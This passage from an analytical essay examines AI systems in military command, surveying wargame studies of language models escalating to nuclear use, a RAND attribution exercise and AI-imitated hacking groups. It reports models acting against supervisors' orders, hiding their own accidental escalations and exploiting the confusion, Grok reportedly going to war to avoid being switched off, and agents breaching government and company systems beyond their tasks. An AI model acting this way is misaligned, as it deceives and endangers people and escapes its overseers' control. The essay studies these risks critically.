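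Barrett also mentions meteorites, whose explosions can resemble nuclear ones. In October 1990, American satellites detected an asteroid exploding over the Pacific, and the Pentagon took months to identify it. About eight asteroids a year explode with the energy of at least a kiloton of TNT. If they are spread evenly across the globe, one explodes within 100 km of Moscow about every 2,000 years, so meteorites are a much smaller worry than an attack by a third party.

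Soviet leaders could also keep the system off in normal times. If a country spends two weeks of the year in crisis, this cuts the time in which a false sign could do harm by about 96 percent. The risk falls by less than that, because cyberattacks and overloaded networks make lost communications more likely during a crisis.

One argument for Perimeter is that it may have made Soviet leaders less hasty. A government that expects to lose its command system has only minutes after a warning to decide whether to launch, before it knows whether the warning is real. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported several American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. If his superiors had believed the alarm and followed the procedure that Podvig describes, they would have sent the preliminary command and then waited for explosions, which would not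 have come. Perimeter made it safer to wait, because retaliation no longer depended on the leaders surviving. Barrett reports that reassuring the leaders of this may have been its main purpose, which would explain why the Soviet Union never announced it.

An AI commander's owner can get much of the same reassurance without automating retaliation. If a backup elsewhere can take over the drones within seconds, the owner does not have to strike back before it knows what happened, and the opponent gains little by destroying the truck carrying the AI. The backup needs authority to recall the drones and keep them safe, but not to attack.

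## Language models playing national leaders

Perimeter's designers decided in advance which signs would count as the destruction of Soviet command. A language model, a program such as ChatGPT that is trained on huge amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks, needs no such list. An officer can describe an event to the model in ordinary words and ask what it means and how to respond. Since 2024, researchers have put these models in charge of countries in simulated crises to test how readily they escalate. None of the published experiments involves the destruction of an AI commander, so the results apply there only by analogy. The closest parallel is a 2026 tournament in which some attacks went further than the attacker intended, and only the attacker knew this was unintended.

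### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight countries for 14 days and chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) points out that GPT-4-Base, which escalated most, was the only model not trained on human ratings of its answers. Newer models have since replaced all five.

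*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the language models in *Human vs. Machine* were "significantly more aggressive" than the national security experts who played the same crisis. *Human vs. Machine*, as quoted in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), makes the weaker claim that the models' responses "can be more aggressive and significantly affected by changes in the scenario".

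Somewhat later models had similar problems. According to Fujimoto and Benz's *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues tested 12 of them in 2025 and found that models sometimes launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, a problem that better reasoning did not solve.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, published the most detailed of these experiments in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two models and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two countries in the game loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army.

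Each turn had four steps:

1. Each model assessed the situation, including how far it could trust the opponent's announcements.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match.
4. The game revealed both actions at once and moved "territory", a general measure of advantage, towards the side that had escalated further.

A lead of five points won the game. The models chose from 30 actions: eight concessions, a return to the positions before the crisis, eleven kinds of diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure, and ten nuclear actions. Payne gave each action a number, from -95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres, but showed the models only descriptions in words.

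The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level or went beyond it.

| Level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use (450) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack (850) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Tactical use means a strike on a military target, while a strategic attack means a strike on cities. The second row probably overstates nuclear use slightly, because a model that threatened cities without firing anything would still count as passing level 450. Payne reports that at least one side passed that level in 95 percent of games.

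No model chose a concession in roughly 650 choices. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting positions, which models picked 45 times. Models de-escalated only by using less force. This is a serious limitation if a state destroys an AI commander by mistake, because states usually repair such damage by apologising, paying compensation or pulling back.

Threats usually did not produce concessions either. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions. For actions at level 450 and above, the figure is 18 percent in the main text but 14 percent (4 of 28) in an appendix table. Payne concludes that nuclear threats more often provoke escalation than compliance. But he does not report how often models de-escalated after ordinary actions, so the threats may have made no difference.

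At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. It went further than announced in 70 percent of its actions at middle levels and 60 percent at high levels. An opponent that trusted Claude's announcements because of its record in minor disputes would have underestimated how far it would go in a serious one.

### Accidents that only one side knew about

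Payne added a rule to represent technical failures, unauthorised actions and garbled orders. If a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the game could replace it with an action one to three steps higher. The chance was 5, 10 or 15 percent, depending on whether the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as low, medium or high. The model was then told that the escalation was an accident, but its opponent was shown only the action.

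Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games (86 percent), on 46 turns in total. Small risks add up quickly over a long crisis. With a 10 percent chance of an accident per action, a country that takes ten nuclear-level actions has about a 65 percent chance of at least one accident.

Two of these accidents turned GPT-5.2's choices into all-out nuclear war. In one game it had chosen a final nuclear warning (950), one step below the maximum. In the other it had chosen several tactical nuclear strikes (725), three steps below the maximum, and had described them as "strictly limited to military targets". The game changed these strikes into an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. According to some of the paper's footnotes, GPT-5.2 chose all-out war in these games, but the main text is more reliable because it explains the accidents and gives the action GPT-5.2 picked each time. Only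 Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

In the game, models were privately told about their own accidents and prompted to consider revealing them. No model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, and some tried to take advantage of the confusion. Claude wrote that its accident might "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing", and Gemini planned to exploit the impression that it took more risks than it did.

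The opponents treated accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude had a "consistent escalation bias". Payne compares this to the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character rather than their circumstances.

The models had good reason to consider that an opponent's unexpected action might be an accident. Payne's figures imply that the models went well beyond their announced action roughly a hundred times, and the 46 accidents could explain up to about 40 percent of those cases.

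Suppose a software fault launches the missile that destroys the armoured truck, and both countries use systems that behave like Payne's models. The attacker's system has information about the fault but advises officers not to disclose it. The owner's system classifies the strike as deliberate, and the attacker's silence seems to confirm this. Both governments might have preferred to treat the loss as an accident, but neither system gives its government the information it needs to do so.

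Staying silent about an accident may have been sensible within the game, because the opponent could not check whether an escalation was really accidental. Real states can offer evidence, such as the launcher's records, or let the other side inspect the site. Payne's prompts only asked models to consider revealing an accident. He did not test what would happen if a government ordered its system to report every accident to the government's own officers and draft a message to the other side.

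### Deadlines

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve ended after 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. GPT-5.2 escalated much further when there was a deadline. In a typical game without one, it peaked at level 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, compared with 900 in a typical game with one. It crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game that had one.

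Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. If its six wins had fallen at random among the twelve games, the chance that all six would be in games with deadlines is about 3 percent. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline against other models, but only two of six with one.

GPT-5.2 launched one of its nuclear strikes on the last turn of a contest over minerals, explaining that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Restraint had been attractive only while more turns remained.

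Payne acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because the games with deadlines also had different stories, some of them more alarming. In one, losing meant the overthrow of the government. But he also reports that GPT-5.2 de-escalated in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, when the game did not enforce the deadline, even though the prompt stated that survival required striking first. This suggests that the deadline itself mattered.

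GPT-5.2's earlier restraint left its opponents badly prepared for the change. In the game that ended with 725 turning into 1,000, Gemini had predicted an all-out conventional attack on the assumption that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold. A defence ministry could also wrongly expect restraint from a model if it tested the model only in slow crises before buying it.

Losing an AI commander creates deadlines. Drones without direction run low on fuel, and a country that can no longer monitor its coast may have only minutes before enemy ships arrive. If officers tell the backup system that they must act within ten minutes, the deadline may change what it recommends as well as how quickly it responds. Officers should therefore state a time limit only when it is real, and ask the system to assess what happened before asking it what to do.

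### Instructions, settings and language

Elbaum and Panter tried to reduce escalation in Rivera and colleagues' wargame without retraining the model. They used Mistral-7B, a small model whose developer had done little to make it cautious. Their two methods were lowering the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its answers are, and adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. They ran each version ten times and calculated an average escalation score per country.

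| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Request to balance goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Request to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

With the original prompt, the model took about 0.08 nuclear actions per country, or roughly six across all ten runs. When asked to think about de-escalation, it took none. Giving it the research summary, which warned that opponents might misinterpret actions and new technologies, had much less effect. Telling a model about a danger may do little unless it also has to apply the warning to its next move.

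Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence is weak support for this, because they tested one small model, ran each version only ten times and scored its aggression but not the quality of its advice. A system that constantly looks for ways to de-escalate might classify the first missile of a real invasion as a minor loss. If fifty words can make a model calmer, different words can probably make it more aggressive, so the wording needs the same protection as any other part of a weapon system.

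Touchent found that asking a model to write out its reasoning can make it more likely to use nuclear weapons. He gave nine models the last move in a board game between two countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons. Launching them guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. When the nuclear-armed country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs, and in 93 percent when it was also told to write all its analysis in English.

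The same English prompt led to launches in only 37 percent of runs when it included an instruction to reason in Japanese. When the whole prompt was in Japanese and did not specify how to reason, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never launched in this scenario. Its reasoning in Japanese often included moral costs and human lives, which were not in the prompt. Other Claude models and Gemini Pro 3.1 showed a similar effect. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, did not, and four of those five launched nearly every time in any language.

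Two allies could therefore give the same model the same report about a destroyed truck and receive different advice because their officers work in different languages. Neither would have any obvious reason to suspect that the language had affected the advice.

### What makes a model recommend an attack

Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, tested which facts lead a model to recommend military intervention. He wrote five scenarios based on recent wars and varied seven facts in each, producing 640 versions. GPT-4o-mini scored each version 100 times on a scale from 0 (definitely do not invade) to 100 (definitely invade), and the average score was about 35.

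High public support at home raised the score by 26 points, and a high chance of quick victory raised it by 23. The costs mattered much less. Widespread international condemnation lowered the score by 9 points, heavy military losses by 8, economic damage by 7 and civilian deaths by 6.

The ranking of the harms depends partly on the numbers Chupilkin chose. Military deaths rose from at most 1,000 to at least 10,000 between the two versions, while civilian deaths rose only from at most 5,000 to at least 10,000. A bigger difference in civilian deaths might have had a bigger effect. The models he tested are also old now, and their scores differed widely. In one scenario the average ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5.

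These scenarios are about starting a war, not retaliating for a lost machine, but two of the results suggest how destroying an AI commander could affect the advice models give both sides. The attacker's chance of a quick victory may rise sharply once the other side's drones have nothing directing them. A model that gives most weight to winning could then recommend a larger attack than anyone had planned when they fired at the truck.

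The owner, by contrast, has a chance to act that is about to disappear. Telling the models that the opportunity was closing did not significantly change GPT-4o-mini's score in that scenario, but it raised Claude Sonnet 3.5's by 19 points. A government that switched from GPT-4o-mini to Claude Sonnet 3.5 could therefore become much more inclined to strike before it was too late, without changing its policy or its prompts.

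### Different answers to the same question

Language models often answer the same question differently when asked again. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured this with eight models and 151 scenarios written by experts. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model advised a nuclear-armed country and had five options: not escalate, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. The researchers asked each question five times and shuffled the options each time.

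All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, a model chose both nuclear and non-nuclear options across its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, but it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, though in only 1.9 percent of its answers.

The models' answers also depended on which country they advised. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers for North Korea and about 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and a good adviser might take them into account. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike had smaller effects, from almost nothing to 8 percentage points.

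A system that judges whether an attack was an act of war is more like a wargame's umpire than a player, because it rules on what has happened. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) tested AI umpires on 378 actions from nine games about an incident in which AI agents broke into a company's servers. For each action, a scripted player claimed a chance of success, the umpire judged the difficulty, and a die roll decided the result. Epstein reran each umpire with the same rolls to see how many results changed.

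Between 3 and 6 percent of results changed when the umpire could only adjust a difficulty set by the rulebook, compared with 14 to 16 percent when it set the difficulty itself. Replacing one company's model with another's added only about 3 percentage points, so the procedure mattered more than the choice of model.

Suppose a state keeps a record of ten incidents to decide whether they add up to an armed attack. If each ruling has a 15 percent chance of changing on a second run, there is about an 80 percent chance that at least one incident will be classified differently. If each has a 5 percent chance, the figure is about 40 percent. Fixed rules make software more consistent, but consistent rulings can still be wrong, and Epstein did not measure which rulings were correct.

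Totals can hide these disagreements. A panel of four AI umpires changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 results, but the number of successful actions changed by only 8 because most of the changes cancelled out. Similarly, two systems could report the same number of hostile acts in a month but classify different acts as hostile.

In *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin (2026) warns that a language model acting as a wargame umpire can cause escalation through its rulings. If the umpire describes an ambiguous move as preparation for an attack, the other player responds to that description. In Rivera and colleagues' experiment, a language model also summarised the state of the world each day, so its summaries may have caused some of the escalation. Matlin would not let any wargame run by language models inform military plans without a safety case that outsiders can audit, but would use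 such games to look for failures in AI advisers.

### Did the rules cause the escalation?

Payne's game rewarded escalation directly. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. A concession would normally have lost territory. Strategic nuclear threats had their full effect on territory only after one side had used nuclear weapons. The stories also encouraged escalation. In the first-strike scenario, according to the prompt, the side that struck first would probably survive, and success required "decisive nuclear action". These conditions make the complete absence of concessions much less surprising.

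In three experiments, how often GPT-5.2 chose to use nuclear weapons depended heavily on the set-up. In Touchent's board game, where a nuclear launch won the game at no risk, it launched in 93 to 100 percent of runs. In Payne's tournament, it crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 64 percent of games but never chose all-out war. When Jensen and colleagues asked it for advice with no reward for winning, it chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of answers.

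Part of the gap between the last two figures comes from how the researchers counted. Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, in which a model had many chances to escalate. He lists only 28 actions at level 450 or above that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also taken such an action on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70, or about 11 percent of all choices.

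The prompts also described invented countries and nobody could die, so a model may have treated the task as a game. Touchent used a board game partly because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about launching a nuclear strike. A model that treated a crisis as real might be more cautious, or it might refuse to help, leaving an officer without an assessment when he needed one. Payne also notes that 21 games are too few to give reliable percentages.

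In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) set out to learn why the models made their decisions as well as what they decided. He says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but armed forces already use AI for analysis, and a model's habits could influence the people it advises. Models can also play thousands of games, which would be far too expensive with human experts. He admits these games are useful only if researchers first establish where models do and do not reason like people.

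He responds to the charge that the prompts determined the results by pointing out that the models behaved very differently with the same prompts. Each model played both countries and kept its own style. This is a good argument that the differences between models are real, but it does not show that the overall level of escalation would be the same under other rules, since a rule can make every model escalate more by a similar amount. The tournament's most reliable results are therefore its internal comparisons, such as GPT-5.2 with and without a deadline, and its least reliable is the rate of nuclear use.

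The silence about accidents is somewhere between the two. Every model behaved the same way, but the game may have given them all a reason to. A version that rewarded both sides for avoiding war would help settle whether it did. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame with AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they argue that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation and that researchers should find out.

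### Newer models, and an AI as the target

Researchers have published little about how the latest models behave in such crises. *Introducing NDM Bench*, which Scale AI published in December 2026, presents a benchmark that the company helped Jensen and colleagues build. The benchmark covers models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Older models still matter to some extent, because users do not always switch quickly. For example, ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia in the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a wargame with fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives.

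Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, tested more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, though only informally. In one scenario, an enemy is about to kill 1,000 civilians, and the only way to stop it is a strike that would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 runs when the other side's civilians were American, but struck 27 times when they were Chinese.

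The pattern also appeared when Claude Sonnet 5.5 played both sides of the same conflict between the United States and China, with text that was identical apart from the names. It struck in 10 of 12 runs as the United States and never as China. Claude Opus 5.5 did not behave this way. If both governments used Sonnet 5.5 to assess the same kind of attack, it would usually advise American officers to strike and Chinese officers not to. A simple check would be to remove the countries' names and see whether the advice changes.

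Fitoussi also reports that Grok would take its country to war to avoid being switched off. His test is too informal to establish that any model has a stable wish to survive, but the result raises a problem for a system that has to judge an attack on itself or a copy of itself. In the armoured truck example, the backup runs the same software as the AI that the missile destroyed. If that software treats its own loss as a disaster, it may give the attack more weight than the owner would. The owner could reduce this risk by having a different model assess the attack and by not identifying the lost model in the report.

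No experiment published up to December 2026 appears to have asked a language model how to respond to the destruction of an opposing AI or of its own side's AI commander. The closest is *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), in which AI-controlled defenders protect an area against AI-controlled intruders. The paper compared defenders under a central AI commander, defenders that divided up the work through an auction, and defenders that acted independently. Intruders got past the auction team least often. The experiment measured how well the defenders shared out their tasks and did not study escalation. However, a force that coordinates by auction has no single commander to destroy, so its opponent has less to gain from a missile strike on one target, and its owner has less reason to see that strike as the start of an offensive.

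The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could tell a model that a missile has destroyed a truck and change only whether the truck carried soldiers, a radio, an AI commander with a backup, or an AI commander without one. They could add a deadline to half the versions and describe some strikes as accidents. To detect a rise from 10 to 15 percent in how often the model recommends retaliation, they would need about 700 independent answers for each version, spread over many wordings. By comparison, Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers for their benchmark.

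## Deciding who controls an attacking machine

Payne's simulated crises had only two countries, so the attacker's identity was never in doubt, even when a model mistook an accident for a deliberate act. In a real crisis, officials may not know who attacked. When a drone or a software agent attacks, they have to find out whose it is, and then whether the person or AI that normally directs it intended the attack. In 2025 RAND tested how American officials and analysts would respond before they knew who was responsible.

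### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times with different players. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts. They played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Each two-hour session had two turns.

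In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world, but nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking control of factories, and nobody knows their goals.

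In the first turn, the players mainly discussed three possible culprits:

| Suspected culprit | Response the players favoured | China's place in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and respond assertively, to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| An AI acting on its own | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

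The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. Mobilising against China conflicts most with the other two, because both need China's close cooperation. Those two conflict less with each other, but they differ in pace. A government can spend weeks building a coalition against terrorists, but it might have only hours to stop an AI that is spreading through networks. Cutting connections to stop the AI could also destroy leads that investigators would need to find terrorists.

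Changing course after a week would be difficult. If the United States had sent forces towards Taiwan in the first turn, China would probably have mobilised too. American officials would then have to ask for help from a government that had just prepared to fight them. China might suspect a trick, because cooperating would mean revealing which of its networks were vulnerable. The players wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI in place before any crisis. In one session, they added that the AI agents would probably have compromised the communications governments would need to coordinate their response.

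Waiting for better evidence is risky too, because more attacks could follow. The players said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. They also wanted ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis, but China could mistake these measures for the start of a mobilisation.

A system that names only the most likely culprit would hide the risk of acting on its answer. Suppose it gives a 50 percent probability to China, 30 percent to an AI acting on its own and 20 percent to terrorists. A government that confronts China would then have an even chance of confronting an innocent country whose help it needs.

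The players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps limit the damage without requiring the government to decide who attacked, as long as it takes them within its own borders, since disabling another country's data centre would itself be a hostile act.

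The exercise is better evidence of why attribution matters than of how well officials would attribute an attack. RAND had decided in advance that the culprit was an AI, and in the second turn it gave players a certainty that real investigators might never reach. Nobody played China, so the exercise did not test whether China would still have cooperated after an American mobilisation. Smith and colleagues also summarise discussions rather than votes, so it is unclear how many players would have recommended confronting China.

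### Four relations between a commander and its unit

Knowing who owns an attacking machine does not show whether the owner wanted the attack. Suppose that before anyone has fired at the armoured truck, one of its hundred drones flies into the other state's patrol boat and kills a sailor. A serial number in the wreckage identifies the drone's owner, but the AI commander may have ordered the attack, allowed it under general instructions, or lost control of the drone, or someone else may have taken over the drone.

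| Relation | What happened | Evidence that would show it | What the victim might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | The AI commander told the drone to hit the boat | A record of the command | Radio traffic just before the attack, other drones moving in support |
| Allowed | The drone had standing permission to ram any vessel that came too close | The standing instructions | Other drones behaving the same way towards other vessels |
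| Lost control | A fault or a broken link sent the drone off course | Error records, recall commands that the drone did not follow | Repeated signals with no effect, a warning from the owner |
| Taken over | A third party sent the drone false commands | Altered software, commands that did not come from the truck | A transmission from an unexpected place, traces in the wreckage |

Most of the evidence in the third column is in the truck or on the owner's other computers, so the victim has to rely on the last column, where one sign can fit several explanations. If the victim's ships detect a burst of encrypted radio traffic seconds before the collision, the AI commander may have been ordering the attack or trying to stop it. An attack by a single drone looks more like a fault than a planned offensive, but a state that wanted to be able to deny an attack would also send only one.

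The owner could publish its records, but records are easy to edit, and the owner might falsely claim a fault or, like the language models in Payne's tournament, stay silent about a real one. A warning is harder to fake if it arrives in time to be useful. A radio message telling the patrol boat that a drone is out of control is much better evidence of a fault if the owner sends it ten minutes before the collision rather than ten minutes after.

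Sometimes the owner does not know either. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research public health spending got into non-public files on an Australian government health platform (Hall, *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*). OpenAI said it became aware of the breach in August. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event, in an email to a general public address. OpenAI later apologised for its slow response (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

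Horowitz told Hall that Australia and OpenAI should be able to resolve the matter, because Australia wants the company there. If the agent had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, China could easily have mistaken the same breach and silence for American espionage.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently without a malicious person behind the attack, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but learned whose it was only when OpenAI said so. Investigators from the evaluation group METR (2026) then spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand the agents' behaviour. California is suing OpenAI over what it calls a foreseeable attack, while OpenAI says the state is singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI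 for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

When an attack was foreseeable, it is harder to tell whether a state allowed it or lost control of the machine. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) argues that the law increasingly relies on objective criteria such as effects, causation and foreseeability when AI carries out a cyber operation. If a navy launches drones that it knows often ignore recall commands, it has accepted the risk of a collision even if it did not order one. The state would be responsible either way under the rules on state organs, because the navy is one of its organs. Foreseeability matters more for how the victim judges the state's intentions, because a government that keeps using a faulty system shows that it cares little about the consequences.

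The same four relations can exist one level up, between the officers and the AI commander. If an intruder takes over the AI commander in the truck, it may send the drone a properly authenticated order to attack. An intercepted copy of that order would prove that the AI commander ordered the attack, but would be misleading about what the government wanted. Investigators therefore have to check each link in the chain separately, including the one between the officers and the government.

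### How AI weakens attribution by habits

Because a cyberattack leaves no wreckage to trace, analysts often identify the attackers by their habits, such as their preferred tools and the order in which they do things. Public catalogues list the habits of well-known hacking groups, many of which work for governments. Specialists call such groups advanced persistent threats, or APTs.

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, argue that AI makes it harder to identify attackers by their habits in two ways. If many attackers use similar AI agents, their habits will become more alike. An AI can also read a group's public profile and imitate the group. A state could then make an attack look like a rival's work, and so could a person with far fewer resources.

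To test this, Balassone and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the profiles of five groups, three linked to Russia, one to China and one to North Korea. The model carried out 20 attacks on two simulated networks, one corporate and one military, each defended by an AI. It broke into the corporate network in all ten attempts but made almost no progress on the military one.

In the early stages, the AI behaved the same way whichever group it was imitating. Differences appeared only later, and almost entirely on the company network, where the AI got far enough to do more. On that network, 55 to 80 percent of the techniques it used were in the documented profile of the group it was imitating.

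The first result is the stronger one, and it implies that defenders who stop an attack early see only the behaviour that all the attackers have in common. The defenders of the military network were the most successful, so they would have learned the least about who was attacking them.

The evidence for imitation is weaker. Hacking groups share many techniques, so an attack that fits one group's profile may fit another's almost as well. When the AI played the North Korean group, 21 of the 38 techniques it used matched the profile. It also failed to reproduce the real groups' custom malware, which can be one of the best clues to their identity. Balassone and colleagues write that the AI's behaviour bore little resemblance to the assigned profiles, because it used at most about a third of the relevant techniques in them. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that analysts could plausibly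 mistake the AI for the real groups.

A better test would have experienced analysts name the group behind each attack without being told that an AI was involved. The study used one attacking model and mainly one software set-up, although a preliminary check with another set-up reproduced the profiles of two groups. Other models might behave differently, and analysts could recognise them by those differences.

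Even imperfect imitation can make it much harder to tell who is responsible for an attack. Suppose two countries are equally likely to be behind an attack, and the attack shows habits typical of the first. If these habits appear in 90 percent of the first country's attacks and only 5 percent of the second's, there is about a 95 percent chance that the first is responsible. If AI allows the second country to imitate the habits in 40 percent of its attacks, that chance falls to 69 percent, which might justify a protest but would be a poor basis for a missile strike.

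### Intelligence sources and motive

One reply is that governments do not identify attackers by their habits alone. Attackers were disguising themselves long before they had AI agents. The World Economic Forum's *International law cannot keep up with cyber-criminals* (2019) warned that they may deliberately make innocent third parties look responsible. The Australian Government says that it takes technical and other contextual information to establish the facts of an attack, and it treats legal attribution as a separate matter. The context can include intercepted conversations, informants and knowledge of who stood to gain. A recording of two officers discussing an operation would be much stronger evidence than the attack's resemblance to anyone's habits.

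AI has also created a new source of evidence, because a company that runs a model on its own servers may be able to see what its customers do with it. BISI's *Anthropic AI cyberattacks* describes a spying operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code assistant against about 30 organisations, which, unlike Anthropic, could not see the attackers' instructions. A company cannot provide this evidence if the attackers run a model on their own computers, as armed forces are likely to do.

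Motive is less reliable evidence of who controls the machine. Anyone who wants to frame a country will pick one with an obvious reason to attack, so the victim would see a plausible motive whether or not that country was responsible. A missing motive can be more informative. If the drone's collision with the patrol boat harms the drone's owner and helps nobody on that side, a fault or a takeover becomes more likely. But the victim may not understand the owner's aims well enough to tell, and in the Robot Insurgency exercise the players could not identify any motive even after they learned that AI agents were responsible.

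Governments will probably still be able to attribute many attacks, but more slowly. Software can compare an attacker's habits with a catalogue within minutes, while an informant's report may take weeks and may be too secret to enter in a battlefield system. If AI makes habits less reliable as clues, an AI commander that must immediately assess an attack loses some of its most easily used evidence. It might then rely too heavily on what is left, such as the assumption that the nearest rival is responsible.

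### Destroying a commander for an act it did not control

A victim can also blame an AI commander for something it did not do. Suppose a militia takes over the drone and flies it into the patrol boat, and the other state responds by destroying the armoured truck. The truck's owner did not order the attack, but it has now suffered a deliberate strike by a state, and its backup system would be right to classify the strike that way. The militia has started an exchange of fire between two governments without losing anything of its own.

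The strike also destroys the system that could have recalled the other 99 drones. It may destroy the command records that could have shown the militia was responsible, unless the owner keeps copies elsewhere.

The victim may still have reason to strike before the facts are clear. If the AI commander is malfunctioning, it may send more drones, and the crews of the other ships cannot be expected to wait for an investigation. Destroying it could protect them, whoever was to blame. But this works only if the AI commander is still directing the drones. If the link is broken or someone else is in control, destroying the truck will not stop the drones already in the air. The victim therefore needs to ask before firing whether the strike would prevent the next attack, which may be easier to establish than who intended the first one.

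Another argument for striking is deterrence. If states accept "we lost control" as an excuse, owners have less reason to maintain their drones and more reason to lie about attacks they ordered. The victim can reduce this problem by demanding compensation and a halt to flights even when it believes the excuse. This penalizes carelessness without treating it as a deliberate attack, although a state that did order the attack may decide it was worth the payment.

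Some measures make sense in all four cases, much like those the RAND players looked for. The patrol boats can shoot down any drone that comes too close, and their government can ask the owner to land the rest. If the drones land, the danger is over for now, whatever caused the collision. This would not prove the owner was innocent, because a commander that had ordered the attack could also land its drones. A refusal would be more informative, though even then the owner might have lost control of all of them.

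Automatic retaliation would leave no time for such a request. Haataja's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* discusses a similar problem with automatic "hack-backs", in which a defensive system answers a cyberattack by attacking computers in another state. To act lawfully, such a system would have to make complex legal and factual judgments, and wrong ones could escalate the conflict. A system that fired a missile at the commander of any attacking drone would need to make the same kind of judgments, with lives at stake if the truck had a crew. An outsider who learned how the system worked could take over one of an AI commander's drones and attack with it, causing the system to destroy the commander.

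## Sabotage of a rival's AI and attacks on data centres

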